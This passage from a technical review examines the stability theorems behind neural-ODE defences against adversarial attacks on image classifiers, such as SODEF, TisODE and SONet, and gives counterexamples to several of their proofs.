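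The eigenvalue condition guarantees a basin around each pattern, but training determines its size and shape. The equation also has stable equilibria that belong to no class. Both terms change sign when x does, so the negative of every planted pattern is a stable equilibrium too. The patterns are linearly independent, so none is the negative of another, and a model for ten digits has at least ten of these extra equilibria. An image that converges to one of them is not classified. A follow-up, *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (2025), extends the planting method to other dynamical systems, including stochastic ones.

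### How SODEF works

Most work in this line builds on SODEF, a defence that Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. In SODEF, a feature extractor, usually a large pretrained network, turns the image into a feature vector z(0). A neural ODE, whose f consists of two fully connected layers, then carries z(0) to z(T), and a final linear layer computes the class scores.

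The final layer contains one unit vector per class, and the score of a class is the inner product of its vector with z(T). Kang and colleagues fix these vectors before training and spread them as widely as possible. For k classes, the best arrangement gives every pair a cosine of 1/(1 − k). With ten classes this is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. Training then encourages well-separated outputs for different classes, which should also keep their equilibria apart.

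The stability argument begins with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which applies to an equilibrium z* where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian J has zero real part. In some neighbourhood of z*, a continuous and invertible change of coordinates turns the flow of f into the flow of the linear system dz/dt = J(z*)·z. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, solutions of the linear system decay to zero, so solutions of the original equation that start near z* converge to it. Kang and colleagues call such an equilibrium "Lyapunov-stable", although it is exponentially stable, which is a stronger property.

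The change of coordinates may distort distances. It preserves the fact that trajectories converge, but not how far apart they move first.

Computing eigenvalues during training is expensive for a large J, so Kang and colleagues use a sufficient condition from the Levy–Desplanques theorem. A matrix is strictly diagonally dominant if, in every row, the absolute value of the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. If the diagonal entries are also negative, every eigenvalue has a negative real part. This leads to three constraints on the features z(0):

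- the average of ‖f(z(0))‖ is below a small constant ε, so features are almost at rest;
- the average of each diagonal entry J_ii is negative;
- for each row i, the average of |J_ii| − Σ_(j≠i) |J_ij| is positive.

In practice, Kang and colleagues replace the constraints with penalties. They add three terms to the usual classification loss at each training example:

‖f(z(0))‖ + 0.05·exp(Σ_i J_ii) + 0.05·exp(Σ_i (−|J_ii| + Σ_(j≠i) |J_ij|)).

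The exponentials approach zero for strongly negative arguments, so these terms cannot dominate the loss by falling without limit.

### What SODEF's theorems establish

According to Kang and colleagues, if z(0) is a stable equilibrium and an attacker moves it slightly, the perturbed state converges back to z(0), so the output for large enough T hardly changes. This explanation of the defence treats the clean feature itself as an equilibrium.

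The paper's own Lemma 3 shows that this cannot hold in general. If the features have a continuous distribution on some open set, no continuous f makes almost all of them stable equilibria. f would have to be zero throughout that set, so J would be zero there too, and a zero matrix has no negative eigenvalues. In fact, almost no feature can be such an equilibrium. An equilibrium whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts attracts every state near it, so some neighborhood of it contains no other equilibrium. There are therefore at most countably many such equilibria, and a continuous distribution assigns them probability zero.

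The original explanation can hold only in the form given at the start of this section, where the clean and perturbed features both converge to a class equilibrium somewhere else. Theorem 4 supports this version by showing that functions satisfying the constraints exist if the features of different classes occupy disjoint sets. In the supplement, Kang and colleagues choose a point z_l inside each class's set and let f(z) = −β(z − z_l) on that set, with β > 0. The Jacobian is then −β times the identity matrix, which is diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal.

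In the proof as written, each component of f depends only on its own coordinate. This fails when two classes share a value in some coordinate, because that component would need two values for the same input. The proof is easy to repair by defining f on each class separately, which is possible because disjoint closed and bounded sets lie a positive distance apart.

A more serious limitation is slow convergence. To satisfy the first constraint, the proof makes β "sufficiently small". If ε = 0.1 and the features of a class extend a distance of 1 from z_l in some coordinate, β must be below 0.1. At T = 5, the value in most of the paper's experiments, more than e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the initial distance to z_l then remains. The theorem holds for every ε > 0, but a smaller ε makes convergence even slower. For this f to shrink distances tenfold by T = 5, β must be about 0.46, and with ε = 0.1 the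 first constraint then requires features to lie within about 0.22 of z_l. The constraints can hold alongside fast convergence only if the extractor already gathers each class into a tight cluster.

Theorem 4 also proves only that such an f exists, not that training finds it. The training conditions allow functions without the intended property, because a constraint on an average permits exceptions. For example, with a single coordinate, if J is −3 at half of the features and +1 at the other half, the average of J is −1 and the average of |J| is 2. The second and third constraints hold, but half of the features are at states where distances grow.

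The penalties apply to each example separately, so they penalize such exceptions heavily, but they sum over the rows of the Jacobian. Consider a diagonal Jacobian with entries −10 and 1. Distances in the second coordinate grow by a factor of about 148 over five time units if the Jacobian stays the same, so the system is unstable. But the sum of the diagonal entries is −9, and the sum in the last penalty is −11. The two exponential penalties together add only about 0.000007 to the loss, so they do almost nothing during training to correct the instability.

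Training also tests stability only at the training features. Kang and colleagues note that for any finite set of features there is an f that makes every one of them a stable equilibrium, but such an f can behave very differently between them. A one-dimensional example is f(z) = −0.05·sin(20πz) with training features at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Each training feature is an equilibrium with J = −π, so every penalty is close to zero. Halfway between adjacent training features, J is +π, and nearby trajectories separate as fast as they converge at the training features.

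None of this gives the size of a basin. The Hartman–Grobman theorem applies in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which may be arbitrarily small, and the limit on the attacker's perturbation applies to the image, not the feature. If the extractor amplifies perturbations by up to L, an image perturbation of size ε can move z(0) by as much as Lε, possibly into another basin. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that an exact bound on the tolerable perturbation is hard to derive, so they measure it by experiment, as they do the effect of T. In their tests, accuracy under attack rose sharply between T = 6 and T = 8, a range the theory does not predict.

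*Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which shares three of SODEF's four authors, later raised a similar reservation. It argues that Lyapunov stability does not necessarily ensure adversarial robustness, and it uses flows that conserve an energy instead.

### What diagonal dominance could prove

SODEF's regularizer points to a stronger guarantee than the one Kang and colleagues derive from it. They use diagonal dominance to control eigenvalues because it takes little computation, but it also controls the logarithmic norm μ(J). In the infinity-norm, μ(J) is the largest of the row sums J_ii + Σ_(j≠i) |J_ij|. If J_ii is negative, the sum for row i equals −(|J_ii| − Σ_(j≠i) |J_ij|), which is negative exactly when the row is strictly diagonally dominant. So a Jacobian with the structure that SODEF encourages has a negative logarithmic norm. *A Hierarchical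 Approach to Stability Assessment of Large Scale Interconnected Networks* (2016) uses this implication in an appendix for interconnected systems similar to power networks, and also states that μ(J) is at least as large as the real part of every eigenvalue. Requiring every eigenvalue to have a negative real part is therefore a weaker condition than requiring μ(J) to be negative.

The linear system and the spiral in the earlier sections both pass an eigenvalue test but fail a diagonal dominance test. They fail because the linear system has an entry of 4 beside a diagonal entry of −1, and the spiral at r = 1 has entries of −100 and 300 beside diagonal entries of −1.

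A negative logarithmic norm gives contraction if it holds throughout a convex region that trajectories do not leave, the setting in which *Separability of Lyapunov Functions for Contractive Monotone Systems* (2016) reviews the theory. A box around an equilibrium is a natural choice. Let f(z*) = 0, and suppose that at every state within infinity-norm distance R of z*,

J_ii + Σ_(j≠i) |J_ij| ≤ −c for every row i, with c > 0.

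The constant solution at z* is a trajectory, so every other trajectory in the box approaches it at rate c and cannot leave. The infinity-norm distance between any two trajectories that start in the box is then at most e^(−cT) times its initial value. This gives a basin of known size and a bound that holds at finite T, both of which SODEF's argument lacked.

Suppose R = 1, c = 0.5 and T = 5, and the clean feature is at distance 0.3 from z*. A perturbation that changes each coordinate of the feature by up to 0.7 keeps it in the box and moves the output by at most 0.7·e^(−2.5), or about 0.06. Whether the label can change then depends on the margin. The bound on the feature perturbation also still has to be converted into a bound on the image perturbation.

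A designer would have to verify the inequality at every state in the box to use this result. SODEF penalises violations only at the training features and only at time zero, although the trajectories then move to other states. Kang and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of J at z(0) and find that all have negative real parts after SODEF training, but this condition is weaker than the inequality, and they check it only at those same initial states.

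The inequality also cannot hold everywhere if the classes have separate equilibria, because two equilibria are a pair of trajectories and the distance between them never shrinks. Each class would need its own box in which the inequality holds, and diagonal dominance must fail somewhere between the boxes.

One experiment in the supplement uses a system that does contract everywhere, f(z) = −CCᵀz with a trained matrix C. Its J is symmetric and, if C has full rank, has only negative eigenvalues. Kang and colleagues present this system as a special case of SODEF and found it more robust than three comparison networks. But its only equilibrium is the origin, which all ten classes share. As T grows, every output approaches zero and the scores lose all information about the class. The network's greater robustness therefore did not come from convergence to separate class equilibria.

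### Equilibria in image space and for outliers

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) presents ASODE, which places the equilibria in image space instead of feature space. ASODE applies the neural ODE directly to the image, as a denoiser that should return a perturbed image to its clean original before a separate network classifies it. It also lets f depend on time.

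Their Theorem 1 assumes that every clean image is an asymptotically stable equilibrium and concludes that, for some δ > 0, every image with a perturbation smaller than δ converges to a clean image. Here too the theorem gives no value for δ, and its assumption conflicts with the paper's own description of the data. Li and colleagues state that each clean image has a small ball of other clean images around it, because a slight change leaves a picture just as recognisable. If all of these were equilibria, each would stay where it is instead of converging to the image at the centre. That image would then not be asymptotically stable, so the assumption never holds for such data.

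When f depends on time, a system can be unstable even if freezing its equation at any moment would give a stable system. Theorem 3 deals with this by requiring f to change slowly and every frozen system to converge exponentially to the equilibrium from every state. Only one equilibrium can have this property, so the theorem cannot apply to two clean images at once. Li and colleagues consider the remaining conditions "implicitly satisfied when t is bounded". But over a bounded time, Grönwall's inequality gives every Lipschitz system an exponential bound of this kind, so satisfying the bound does not show that a system converges.

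The stability penalties in the printed training loss also fail to enforce the sign of J's diagonal entries. The constraint requires these entries to be negative, but both penalties contain only their absolute values. They reward an entry of +10 exactly as much as −10, although a positive entry pushes states away from the clean image and a negative one pulls them in. The sign must therefore come from another term, which trains the flow to map randomly perturbed copies of an image back to the original. This makes ASODE in effect a trained denoiser, and its robustness has to be judged by experiment.

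Li and colleagues' own illustration of asymptotic stability shows how strongly the final distance from equilibrium depends on T. In their example, dz/dt = 0.1·z(1 − z), every positive starting state converges to 1. A state that starts at 0.5 has reached only 0.62 at T = 5, the value in their experiments, so about three quarters of the perturbation remains. It takes 22 time units to reach 0.9, and a state that starts at 0.01 takes 68.

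*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) presents AROS, which applies SODEF's method to a different task, detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. An example is a photograph of a texture given to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The AROS network has two outputs, "in-distribution" and "outlier". Mirzaei and Mathis have no real outliers to train on, so they fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each training class and sample artificial outliers where its density is low. They then train a neural ODE with SODEF's penalties and weights, T = 5, and a final layer whose weights are orthogonal to keep the two groups apart.

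Mirzaei and Mathis take the supporting theorems from the earlier work, so the same gaps remain. Their stated aim is to make in-distribution and outlier features stable equilibria. Lemma 3 of Kang and colleagues applies directly to the artificial outliers, because a Gaussian distribution restricted to its low-density region is continuous. The feature extractor that Mirzaei and Mathis use was also trained on attacked images (adversarial training), so the stability penalties are not the only possible source of robustness.

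Outliers raise a difficulty that ordinary classification need not have, because the low-density region surrounds each class. Suppose a closed surface of outlier features encloses an in-distribution equilibrium, and every state on the surface converges to an outlier equilibrium. Basins are open and do not overlap, so a connected surface covered by basins must lie in a single one. The flow would then carry the whole surface into a small neighbourhood of one outlier equilibrium outside it. But a surface cannot move continuously off a point it encloses without crossing that point, and no trajectory from the surface can reach the in-distribution equilibrium in finite time. So some outliers must fail to converge to an outlier equilibrium, whatever f is. These exceptions may form a very thin set, but states near it can take arbitrarily long to converge, so some may not have converged by the fixed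 time T = 5.

### Training the basins themselves

SODEF, ASODE and AROS encourage stability near individual data points but do not control the shape of the basins of attraction. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that the resulting basins do not match the classifier's decision regions. Their model, Zubov-Net, learns a Lyapunov-like function W_i for each class i and predicts the class whose function has the lowest value at the final state. The same functions therefore define both the decision regions and the intended basins.

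The link to the true basins comes from a theorem of Vladimir Zubov. Let W be zero at an equilibrium and approach 1 at the edge of the region where W < 1. Under mild conditions, this region is exactly the basin of the equilibrium if and only if

dW/dt = −Φ·(1 − W)

along every trajectory in it, where Φ is positive except at the equilibrium. The equation makes 1 − W grow in proportion to itself. A state with W < 1 therefore moves towards W = 0, while a state with W = 1 never gets any closer.

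Luo and colleagues turn the equation into a consistency loss. For each class, it is the largest squared violation of the equation anywhere in the region W_i < 1, and the total is the sum over classes. They prove that if this loss is exactly zero, the intended basins equal the true ones and do not overlap. They also derive a certified radius for a correctly classified image x with label y and feature h(x):

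ε* = (1 − W_y(h(x)))/(L_φ·L_W),

where L_φ and L_W are Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W_y. Perturbations smaller than ε* cannot raise W_y to 1, so the perturbed feature stays in the basin. Unlike the theorems behind SODEF and ASODE, this result states a size.

However, Zubov-Net's construction rules out a consistency loss of zero. It sets W_i = 1 − exp(−V_i), where V_i is the output of a neural network plus a multiple of the squared distance to the equilibrium. V_i is finite at every state, so W_i is always below 1, and the region W_i < 1 is the whole space for every class. But Luo and colleagues prove that zero loss would make these regions disjoint. Zero loss, which their guarantees assume, is therefore impossible with two or more classes, and the formula for ε* would certify every image for every class.

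A weaker version of the idea works, in which the equation must hold only where W_i is below a threshold ρ < 1. Within that region W_i decreases, so trajectories stay inside and converge to the equilibrium of class i. The regions of different classes cannot overlap, since no state converges to two equilibria. If a perturbed feature starts with W_y < ρ, W_y therefore remains the lowest of the W_i at all times, so T need not be large. The certified radius becomes (ρ − W_y(h(x)))/(L_φ·L_W).

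But the label is already correct at time zero. The radius depends on the feature extractor and W_y, and neither f nor T appears in it. If the regions are disjoint, a classifier that applied the functions W_i directly to the features, without any neural ODE, would have the same certificate. The flow may still help in practice, but this proof doesn't show that it does.

Training does not establish even the weaker condition. The algorithm uses violations at a sample of states instead of the largest violation. The sample consists of points on the training trajectories and nearby points found by five steps of gradient ascent. Luo and colleagues leave the case of a small but nonzero loss to future work. Stronger attraction is also not necessarily better. A variant that allowed W to fall faster than the equation prescribes made it fall about twice as fast on average, but was less accurate under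 noise and attack.

Some designs avoid sampling altogether. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, point out that methods which enforce a stability condition at finitely many points need separate verification, and that this usually certifies only a smaller region. They instead build the condition into f. Their model takes the output of an arbitrary neural network and corrects it along the gradient of a learned function V, so that

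∇V·f = −ω·(1 − V²)

holds at every state, with ω positive away from the equilibrium. V decreases wherever it is between 0 and 1 and is constant along trajectories where it equals 1. The region V < 1 is then exactly the basin, before any training and after it. Harting and colleagues also prove that such models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium on its basin.

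They designed the model to learn physical systems from measured trajectories, and it has a single equilibrium. Other constructions guarantee several stable equilibria but, according to Harting and colleagues, don't explicitly describe each one's basin. A classifier would need that description for every class. It would also need bounds on how far an attacker can move the features and on how long the slowest features take to converge.

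## The case from curves that do not cross and layers that preserve size

Some designs do not use class equilibria and basins. One group relies on the fact that the trajectories of a neural ODE cannot cross, so neighbouring trajectories should confine a perturbed state. Another uses layers that preserve the size of signals, which are therefore expected not to amplify perturbations. Both properties come from the architecture, so they hold before training starts, and the designer does not need to know where the data lie.

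The second expectation is correct for linear layers, because the difference of two solutions is also a solution, so its length is preserved too. The f of a neural ODE is not linear, so the claim needs a separate proof in that case.

### What curves that cannot cross enclose

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, proposed the non-crossing argument to explain an experiment. They compared convolutional networks, the standard type for images, with networks of about the same number of weights in which a neural ODE replaced a residual block. They trained both on MNIST images with and without random noise, then attacked images that the networks classified correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in a single step, left the neural ODE with 71.5% accuracy at ε = 0.3 and the convolutional network with 54.2%.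 Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many small steps, left them with 64.7% and 32.9% at ε = 0.2. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, PGD at ε = 5/255 left them almost equal, at 12.3% and 11.2%.

Their explanation starts from a classical theorem that two solutions with different starting states never meet if f is continuous in t and Lipschitz in z. When the state is a single number, this means that a solution curve plotted against time stays between any two curves it starts between. A perturbation that keeps the starting state between those of the two outer curves therefore moves the output by no more than the distance between these curves at time T.

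This is true, but the outer curves may be far apart by then. In dz/dt = 5z no two curves cross, yet two that start 0.02 apart are about 3 apart at T = 1. In one dimension, non-crossing preserves order, so a larger starting state always gives a larger output. Therefore, if both ends of an interval of starting states give outputs in the same class, and the outputs of that class form an interval, every starting state in between has the same label.

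In two dimensions even the order disappears. The curves now run through a three-dimensional space with axes t, x and y, where two curves enclose nothing and a third can go around them. Take

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = sin(50πx).

The states (0, 0) and (0.02, 0) are equilibria. The state halfway between them, (0.01, 0), moves upwards at speed 1 and reaches (0.01, 1) at t = 1. Its distance from each equilibrium has grown from 0.01 to about 1, although no trajectories have crossed.

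A ring of neighbouring states still encloses the states inside it, because the flow map is continuous and invertible, but the ring can change shape. The flow of dx/dt = 3x, dy/dt = −3y turns a circle of radius 0.01 into an ellipse about 0.4 long and 0.001 wide at T = 1. A perturbed state that starts inside the circle can end up anywhere along that length.

Non-crossing also cannot explain why one neural ODE is more robust than another, because every neural ODE with a Lipschitz f has this property. Convolutional networks are Lipschitz too, so there is also a bound on how far their output can move, although Yan and colleagues see no such bound and contrast them with neural ODEs on that basis.

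The theorem also applies only to exact solutions, but Yan and colleagues solved their equations by Euler's method with steps of 0.1. For f(z) = −15z, each step multiplies the state by −0.5, so curves on opposite sides of zero swap places. Steps of this size are guaranteed to keep different states different only if the Lipschitz constant of f is below 10.

The argument has nevertheless spread to medical imaging. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) argues that neural ODEs should be robust because one known curve restricts where neighbouring curves can go.

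### The steady-state penalty of TisODE

Yan and colleagues wanted to bring neighbouring curves closer together, but thought it too difficult to limit the Lipschitz constant of f directly. They instead proposed the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE), which changes the neural ODE in two ways.

The first is to let f depend only on the state, not on time. A trajectory that starts at a later point of another trajectory, z̃(0) = z(T′), then follows the same path with a head start, so z̃(t) = z(t + T′). The two outputs differ by

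z̃(T) − z(T) = z(T + T′) − z(T) = ∫ f(z(t)) dt, taken from T to T + T′.

The second change makes this integral small by adding a term to the loss for each training example. The term is 0.1 times the length of the vector ∫ |f(z(t))| dt, taken from T to 2T. A small value means that the state has almost stopped moving by time T.

The derivation treats z(T′) as a perturbed copy of z(0), so it covers only perturbations that lie on the clean trajectory. In the MNIST model, the state is a feature map with 64 channels, and an attacker can move it in thousands of directions, only one of which points along the trajectory. Even along the trajectory, the penalty covers only perturbations that move the state forward. A perturbation that moves it backward gives the output z(T − T′), which depends on f before time T, where there is no penalty.

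Kang and colleagues, who proposed SODEF, object that the identity map satisfies every TisODE constraint. With f = 0, curves don't cross, f doesn't depend on time and the penalty is zero, but every perturbation reaches the output unchanged. The constraints therefore don't ensure robustness. The identity is a mild counterexample, though, because its amplification factor is exactly 1 and the layers around it may be robust.

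The flow with dy/dt = sin(50πx) is a worse example. Suppose the training features lie at x = 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on. Each is an equilibrium, so the penalty is exactly zero, but a feature being at rest doesn't restrict how nearby points move. At T = 1, the flow amplifies very small perturbations of these features by a factor of about 157.

In the experiments, the penalty helped against the weaker attack, FGSM, but hardly at all against the stronger one, PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.7% under FGSM and from 13.0% to 13.2% under PGD. Kang and colleagues later trained both models without noisy images. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, the plain neural ODE's accuracy was then 0.29% and TisODE's was 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, TisODE did slightly worse than the plain neural ODE under PGD, with 7.4% compared with 7.8%.

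### Eigenvalues frozen in time

The idea of preserving the size of signals comes from work on training very deep networks. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, treat a residual network as Euler's method for

dy/dt = σ(K(t)ᵀy + b(t)),

where σ is the activation function and K(t) and b(t) are the weights and biases at depth t. They warn that an unstable equation makes predictions very sensitive to small changes in the input, and mention adversarial attacks as an example. Their condition for stability is that K(t) changes "sufficiently slow" and that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian J(t) has a positive real part at any time.

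Haber and Ruthotto also argue that the real parts of the eigenvalues shouldn't be far below zero. Strongly negative values shrink the differences between inputs until the network can no longer distinguish them, and the gradients needed for training vanish. Their example uses ten identical layers in the plane, a step size of 0.1 and three choices of the weight matrix K. When both eigenvalues are 2, two features that start close together move off in opposite directions. When both are −2, all features shrink towards the origin. When the eigenvalues are ±i, the features rotate and roughly keep their distances. Haber and Ruthotto therefore keep the real parts near zero by using antisymmetric weight matrices (Kᵀ = −K) or Hamiltonian systems, the energy-conserving equations of mechanics. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same eigenvalue condition,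 again with adversarial attacks as a motive.

The condition does not guarantee stability even when J is constant along each trajectory. In the flow with dy/dt = sin(50πx), x stays constant, so J does too. Both of its eigenvalues are zero at every state, as Haber and Ruthotto want, but displacements in the x direction still grow in proportion to time. For a constant matrix, eigenvalues with zero real part keep displacements bounded only if they have a full set of eigenvectors, and this J lacks one.

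Haber and Ruthotto also replace J with K in the test, on the grounds that σ never decreases. But J is K transposed with each row multiplied by the slope of σ at that unit, and this can change the sign of the eigenvalues' real parts. For example, if Kᵀ has rows (1, −4) and (1, −2), its eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.32i. If the first unit has slope 1 and the second is nearly saturated, with slope 0.1, then J has rows (1, −4) and (0.1, −0.2) and eigenvalues 0.4 ± 0.2i. If K is antisymmetric, J's eigenvalues stay imaginary for any positive slopes.

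The warning about slow change matters most. A standard example, which University of Pittsburgh's *Homework 5* attributes to Markus and Yamabe, is the linear system dx/dt = A(t)x in which A(t) has the rows

(−1 + 1.5·cos²t, 1 − 1.5·sin t·cos t) and (−1 − 1.5·sin t·cos t, −1 + 1.5·sin²t).

At every t the trace is −0.5 and the determinant is 0.5, so the eigenvalues are always −0.25 ± 0.66i. A designer who checked them at each moment would expect all solutions to decay. But direct substitution confirms that

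x(t) = e^(t/2)·(cos t, −sin t)

is a solution, and it grows without limit. Since the system is linear, the difference between two trajectories can be this solution. Two states that start 0.01 apart in the direction (1, 0) are 0.12 apart at t = 5.

The symmetric part of A(t) has eigenvalues 0.5 and −1 at all times, so distances grow at rate 0.5 in one direction and shrink at rate 1 in the perpendicular direction. The growing direction is (cos t, −sin t), which turns clockwise at one radian per time unit. The antisymmetric part of A(t) turns displacements clockwise at the same speed, so a displacement that starts in the growing direction stays in it. If A stopped changing, the displacement would turn away from that direction and eventually shrink. The logarithmic norm in the 2-norm is 0.5, which is the exact growth rate here.

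How slow is slow enough? *Analysis of Linear Time-Varying & Periodic Systems* (2022) studies the same matrix with ωt in place of t, so that the growing direction turns at speed ω. In axes that turn with it, the system has constant coefficients and an explicit solution. The eigenvalues of A(t) are −0.25 ± 0.66i for every ω, but the behaviour is not the same:

| Turning speed ω | Long-run behaviour of the gap between trajectories | Largest amplification at t = 1 |
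| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Decays at rate 0.25 | 1.49 |
| 0.28 | Decays at rate 0.04 | 1.56 |
| 1 | Grows at rate 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 2 | Decays at rate 0.25 | 1.49 |

Solutions decay if ω is below 0.29 or above 1.71, and some grow in between. For this matrix, "sufficiently slow" therefore means ω below 0.29, but finding that threshold required solving the equation. The last column matters more for a classifier that reads its output at T = 1. It shows amplification above 1 at every speed in the table, including zero, with little variation. The eigenvalue test therefore correctly predicts long-run decay when the matrix changes slowly enough, but it does not rule out growth at short times.

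The test can also fail in the other direction. Lund University's *2019 Linear System Lecture 2* (2019) gives a rotating system that is stable although one eigenvalue is always positive, and an unstable one whose eigenvalues are always −1. Mierczyński (2014), in *Instability in linear cooperative systems of ordinary differential equations*, constructs a system whose solutions grow because it switches abruptly between two constant matrices. Each matrix has a largest eigenvalue of −1/2, but their slowest-decaying directions lie close to different axes. A residual network similarly switches to a new weight matrix at every layer.

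Haber and Ruthotto address this by penalizing the squared difference between the weights of adjacent layers. The penalty favours slow change but sets no threshold for how slow it must be. J(t) depends on the slopes of σ as well as on K(t), so it can change quickly as the state moves, even when every layer has the same weights.

### SONet's theorem and its proof

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) turned the antisymmetric design into a defence called SONet in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. They conclude from their own tests that SONet's apparent resistance to attack comes mainly from gradient masking, in which attacks fail because they cannot use the model's gradients. The paper's stability theorem is a separate claim from this explanation of the test results.

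A SONet block has a state x and an auxiliary state z, which follow

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx), dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz).

The two weight matrices are W and −Wᵀ, so the combined matrix is antisymmetric. The damping γ is a small positive number, and the output is z(T). If σ were the identity and γ were zero, the flow would rotate the combined state (x, z) and preserve all distances.

Theorem 3.1 states that if σ is strictly increasing and γ is small and positive, then for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that two inputs at most ε apart give outputs at most δ apart, for every T. Huang and colleagues stress that ε doesn't depend on T, which continuity alone would not ensure. This is close to a robustness guarantee, although the theorem gives no formula for ε.

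The proof first writes J as the product of a diagonal matrix of slopes and the antisymmetric matrix minus γI. It then shows that every eigenvalue of this product has a negative real part, and finally concludes from this that ‖(x(t), z(t))‖ ≤ ‖(x(0), z(0))‖.

That last inequality bounds only the distance of one trajectory from the origin, so the claim about pairs doesn't follow.

The inequality is also false, as a block with one-dimensional x and z shows. Let W = 1 and γ = 0.01, and let σ be a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Start at x = z = 1, which follows the paper's rule of setting z(0) = x(0). Then

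dx/dt = σ(−1.01) = −0.101 and dz/dt = σ(0.99) = 0.99.

x falls slowly while z rises almost ten times as fast. Half the squared length of the state initially changes at the rate x·(dx/dt) + z·(dz/dt) = −0.101 + 0.99 = 0.889, so the length grows, from 1.41 at the start to 2.10 at t = 1 and about 3.2 at t = 4. The eigenvalues of J at the start are −0.0055 ± 0.32i, so their real parts are negative, as the proof requires. The proof's error is to draw a conclusion about length from these eigenvalues, because negative real parts don't prevent temporary growth, as in the linear system with the entry 4.

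Huang and colleagues leave out biases "without loss of generality", but a nonzero bias makes the failure even clearer. A state that starts at the origin then immediately moves away, so its length rises from zero.

### What the antisymmetric structure does guarantee

A different argument does prove that trajectories converge. Write v for the combined state (x, z), S for the antisymmetric matrix, and u = (S − γI)v for the inputs to the activation function, so that dv/dt = σ(u). Assume that σ(0) = 0, and add up the integrals of the activation:

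V = Σ ∫ σ(s) ds, taken from 0 to u_i for each unit i.

Each integral is positive unless u_i = 0. The rate of change of V is σ(u)ᵀ(S − γI)σ(u). An antisymmetric matrix contributes nothing to such a product, which leaves

dV/dt = −γ‖σ(u)‖².

V is therefore a Lyapunov function, and with zero bias every trajectory converges to the origin. In the one-dimensional block above, V falls from 0.541 to 0.522 by t = 4, while the length of the state more than doubles. Ehrhardt and colleagues use the same kind of sum as the conserved energy of a Hamiltonian network. With tanh activation, each term in the sum is a log cosh.

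The theorem's claim about pairs also holds if all trajectories converge to one equilibrium and the inputs lie in a bounded set, because the compactness argument of Rüffer and colleagues then applies. As with the spiral, this argument shows only that some ε exists, and it may be tiny.

How tiny depends on the damping. In the one-dimensional block with W = 1, γ = 0 and tanh as the activation, V is constant along each trajectory, and every trajectory is a closed loop around the origin. Near the origin, a loop takes 2π ≈ 6.3 time units. Further out, tanh saturates and the state moves at nearly constant speed, so longer loops take longer. A loop that starts from (R, 0), with R well above 1, takes about 4(R + 0.69) time units.

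Two trajectories that start at (5, 0) and (5.05, 0) therefore have periods of about 22.8 and 23.0. The outer one falls another 0.2 time units behind on each circuit. After about 57 circuits they are on opposite sides of the origin, between 8 and 10 apart. A smaller initial gap only delays this, so without damping no ε works for all T. With damping, both trajectories spiral inwards over a time proportional to 1/γ, drifting apart as they do, so the largest amplification grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ.

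The leaky ReLU used in SONet avoids this drift in a one-dimensional block without bias, because doubling the state doubles its speed, so all loops take equally long. But the theorem covers every strictly increasing activation. Huang and colleagues also set γ to zero in their experiments unless they state otherwise, and when γ is zero, the theorem doesn't apply and V never decreases.

Without damping, the flow preserves volume because the diagonal of S is zero. If it shrinks some displacements of the combined state, it must stretch others, so its worst-case amplification is never below 1. Ehrhardt and colleagues derive the same lower bound for Hamiltonian networks from a related property. The lower bound helps training: Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021) prove in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design* that gradients in a broad class of these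 networks cannot vanish at any depth, though keeping them from exploding still takes regularization. Robustness requires an upper bound on amplification, which the design does not guarantee.

Whether a network preserves size also depends on how it solves the equation. For a pure rotation at one radian per time unit, an Euler step of size h multiplies every length by √(1 + h²). Ten steps of 0.1 increase lengths by 5%, but ten steps of 1, the step size of an ordinary residual network, multiply them by 32. Haber and Ruthotto therefore add damping or use solvers designed for Hamiltonian systems. Even the Hamiltonian solvers preserve the energy only if the weights are the same in every layer.

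The logarithmic norm gives an upper bound on pairs that does hold. For slopes d_i and entries s_ij of S, the symmetric part of J has off-diagonal entries s_ij·(d_i − d_j)/2. If all units have the same slope, these entries are zero and distances cannot grow, as in the linear case. If the slopes lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is at most ‖S‖/2, and damping only lowers it. Hence

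‖v(T) − v′(T)‖ ≤ e^(‖S‖T/2)·‖v(0) − v′(0)‖

for any two trajectories v and v′, even if the weights change quickly with time. The Grönwall bound for the same network is e^(‖S‖T), so antisymmetry halves the exponent. With ‖S‖ = 2 and T = 1, the guaranteed limit on amplification falls from 7.4 to 2.7.

This bound is useful only if ‖S‖, which equals ‖W‖ in SONet, stays small. Huang and colleagues present the lack of explicit regularization as a strength of the design. They train without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so nothing in their method limits ‖W‖.

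## The case for bounded response to disturbances

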